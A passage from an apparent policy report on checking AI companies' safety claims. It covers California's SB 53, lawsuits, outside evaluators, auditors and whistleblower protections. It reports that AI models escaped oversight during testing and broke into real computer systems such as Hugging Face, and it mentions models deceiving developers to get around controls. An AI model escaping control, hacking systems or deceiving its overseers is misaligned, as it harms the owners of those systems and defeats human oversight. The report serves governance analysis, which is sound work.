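| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Misleading the regulator | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US securities law | Companies selling shares | Misleading investors | No fixed limit, because investors can sue for their losses |
| FTC Act | Most businesses | Misleading customers | Usually an order first, then over $50,000 for each breach of it |

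### What governments have enforced so far

California has not announced any fine under SB 53. The first public accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, the group that Johnston runs, said OpenAI had released its model GPT-5.3-Codex without special safeguards. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework called for those safeguards at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

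OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for that ability. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. Whoever was right, the dispute exposes a weakness in SB 53. Each company writes the framework it has to obey, and vague wording makes a framework harder to violate.

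The act also did not cover the year's best-known incident. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the state did not think the incident met the threshold for a mandatory report. Under SB 53, an incident must generally involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also qualify, but not if this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

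Older laws have been more useful. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, citing its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while missing signs that they had already escaped. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents.

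No court has yet ruled on these claims. An OpenAI spokesman said the state was singling the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The unfair competition law allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation, so the fines for 400 violations could equal the largest single fine under SB 53. If the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation, the total could be far higher.

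Private groups are trying the same route. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other organisations joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. Private groups cannot collect SB 53's fines, and these four are asking for a court order. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT's users and the company's alleged failure to make the dangers clear (SiliconANGLE, *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

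### Who may exaggerate freely

Suppose a lobbyist for a large frontier developer tells a legislator that the company's models have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, when the company believes the chance is 10%. The company could face a fine under SB 53. If the adviser, who works for no AI company, told the legislator the same thing, it would almost certainly be legal.

The US Constitution protects many lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals. In 2016, a federal appeals court struck down Ohio's ban on false statements in election campaigns. Campaigners may therefore say that extinction from AI is certain, and presidents may call the danger a hoax, even if they don't believe it.

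There are exceptions. A charity that lies to donors about how it will spend their money commits fraud, and an adviser who gives Congress a false estimate under oath could commit perjury. But a prosecutor would have to prove that the adviser did not believe the 50% estimate, which would be hard without a diary or a candid email.

Holding companies to a stricter standard is reasonable because they have evidence about their models that nobody else can see. Extending the ban to everyone would be dangerous. Officials would have to decide which risk estimates were false, when serious people give figures from almost zero to 99.9%, and a government could prosecute whichever side it disliked. Without a wider ban, reputation is the main check on advocates and politicians, and it is a weak check in private meetings, where nobody records what they said.

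### Outside evaluators and their contracts

An evaluator can examine a company's claim long before a court does, but only on terms the company accepts. In METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, for example, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could therefore judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from the evidence as described, but not whether the description was accurate.

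Anthropic did not use its right to veto or redact the review, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented. But a right to veto reviews can distort the public record even if a company seldom uses it. Suppose evaluators write 100 reviews of AI companies, 60 favourable and 40 critical, and companies quietly block half of the critical ones. The public sees 80 reviews, and 75% of them are favourable instead of 60%. Evaluators may also soften a draft to avoid a veto.

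The terms for METR's November assessment were better. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether its findings depended heavily on that material.

Preparing for an evaluator can also make a company look harder at its own records. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which its models broke into real computer systems. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that, while assembling material for the evaluator METR, the company discovered a set of transcripts this search had missed and found a fourth break-in among them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Outsiders who had read only the first announcement could not have known that a case was missing.

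### Auditors by the end of the year

According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. The commitments are voluntary, but a company that advertised an audit it never had could violate the FTC Act by deceiving its customers.

The companies will have to choose their auditors before they know what the auditors should check, because minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. The companies will presumably also pay the auditors, and an auditor who depends on a client for a lot of money has a strong reason to overlook problems. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000 and approved its accounts, which turned out to be fraudulent.

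Changing who pays auditors can make their reports more honest. In a 2013 paper, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues described an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut their emissions. AI is harder to measure than smoke, but the White House could also have AI auditors paid from a central fund.

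### People on the inside

Employees may know that a company's private opinion differs from its public one, but the company can discourage them from saying so. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in *Vox* that people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, so outsiders could not tell whether few former employees complained because they were content. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, and OpenAI released former staff from the promise.

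The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers that worried them came from legal activities. They asked companies to end such agreements, set up anonymous ways to report concerns, and not punish staff who went public after other methods had failed.

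SB 53 grants part of this. A developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report. If an employee shows in court that reporting contributed to their firing, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

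SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. Late amendments removed protection for contractors, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes critics' complaints about how few people qualify. SB 53 also does not protect anyone for talking to a reporter, as employees of Anthropic and OpenAI did about their unreleased models. Nor does it protect an outside adviser who has seen a confidential test, which is another reason to negotiate the confidentiality agreement carefully.

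In the EU, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had legal protection against retaliation since August 2026, and contractors are included.

### One claim, every check

Suppose a large developer that is about to sell shares announces, "Our model poses low catastrophic risk." The claim could be a lie, an honest mistake or a half-truth, and laws, auditors and whistleblowers are each better at catching some of these than others.

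| Check | What it could catch | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Emails showing that the company thought the risk was high, or had never tested for it | A careful estimate that is wrong |
| EU AI Act | A safety document that misleads the regulator | A misleading remark to a newspaper |
| Securities law | Facts missing from the prospectus that would worry investors | A danger to the public that would not affect the shares |
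| FTC | A safety claim that deceives customers | A claim about a model that only the company uses |
| Outside evaluator | Weak tests and conclusions that do not follow from them | Evidence the company never hands over |
| Auditor | Safety procedures that staff skipped | Procedures that staff followed but that do not work |
| Whistleblower | A private belief that contradicts the public claim | A danger that nobody inside has noticed |

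A company can make its argument easier to challenge by splitting it into specific claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) splits its argument about misaligned models into eight claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and lists ways the argument could be wrong. An evaluator can dispute one claim without refuting the whole conclusion. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, but this does not replace an outside review.

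Even if all these checks worked perfectly, they would miss how risks accumulate across companies and years. Suppose five companies each correctly estimate a 1% chance per year that their models will cause a catastrophe, and each calls this "low". If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Every company has told the truth about its own models, but a legislator who hears "low" five times will badly underestimate the total risk.

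The legislator should therefore ask each company what probability it means by "low", over what period, and who outside the company has seen the evidence. An employee, an auditor or the Attorney General could show that a claim like "below 1% a year, and METR has seen the tests" was false, but would find that very hard to do if the company had only said "low".
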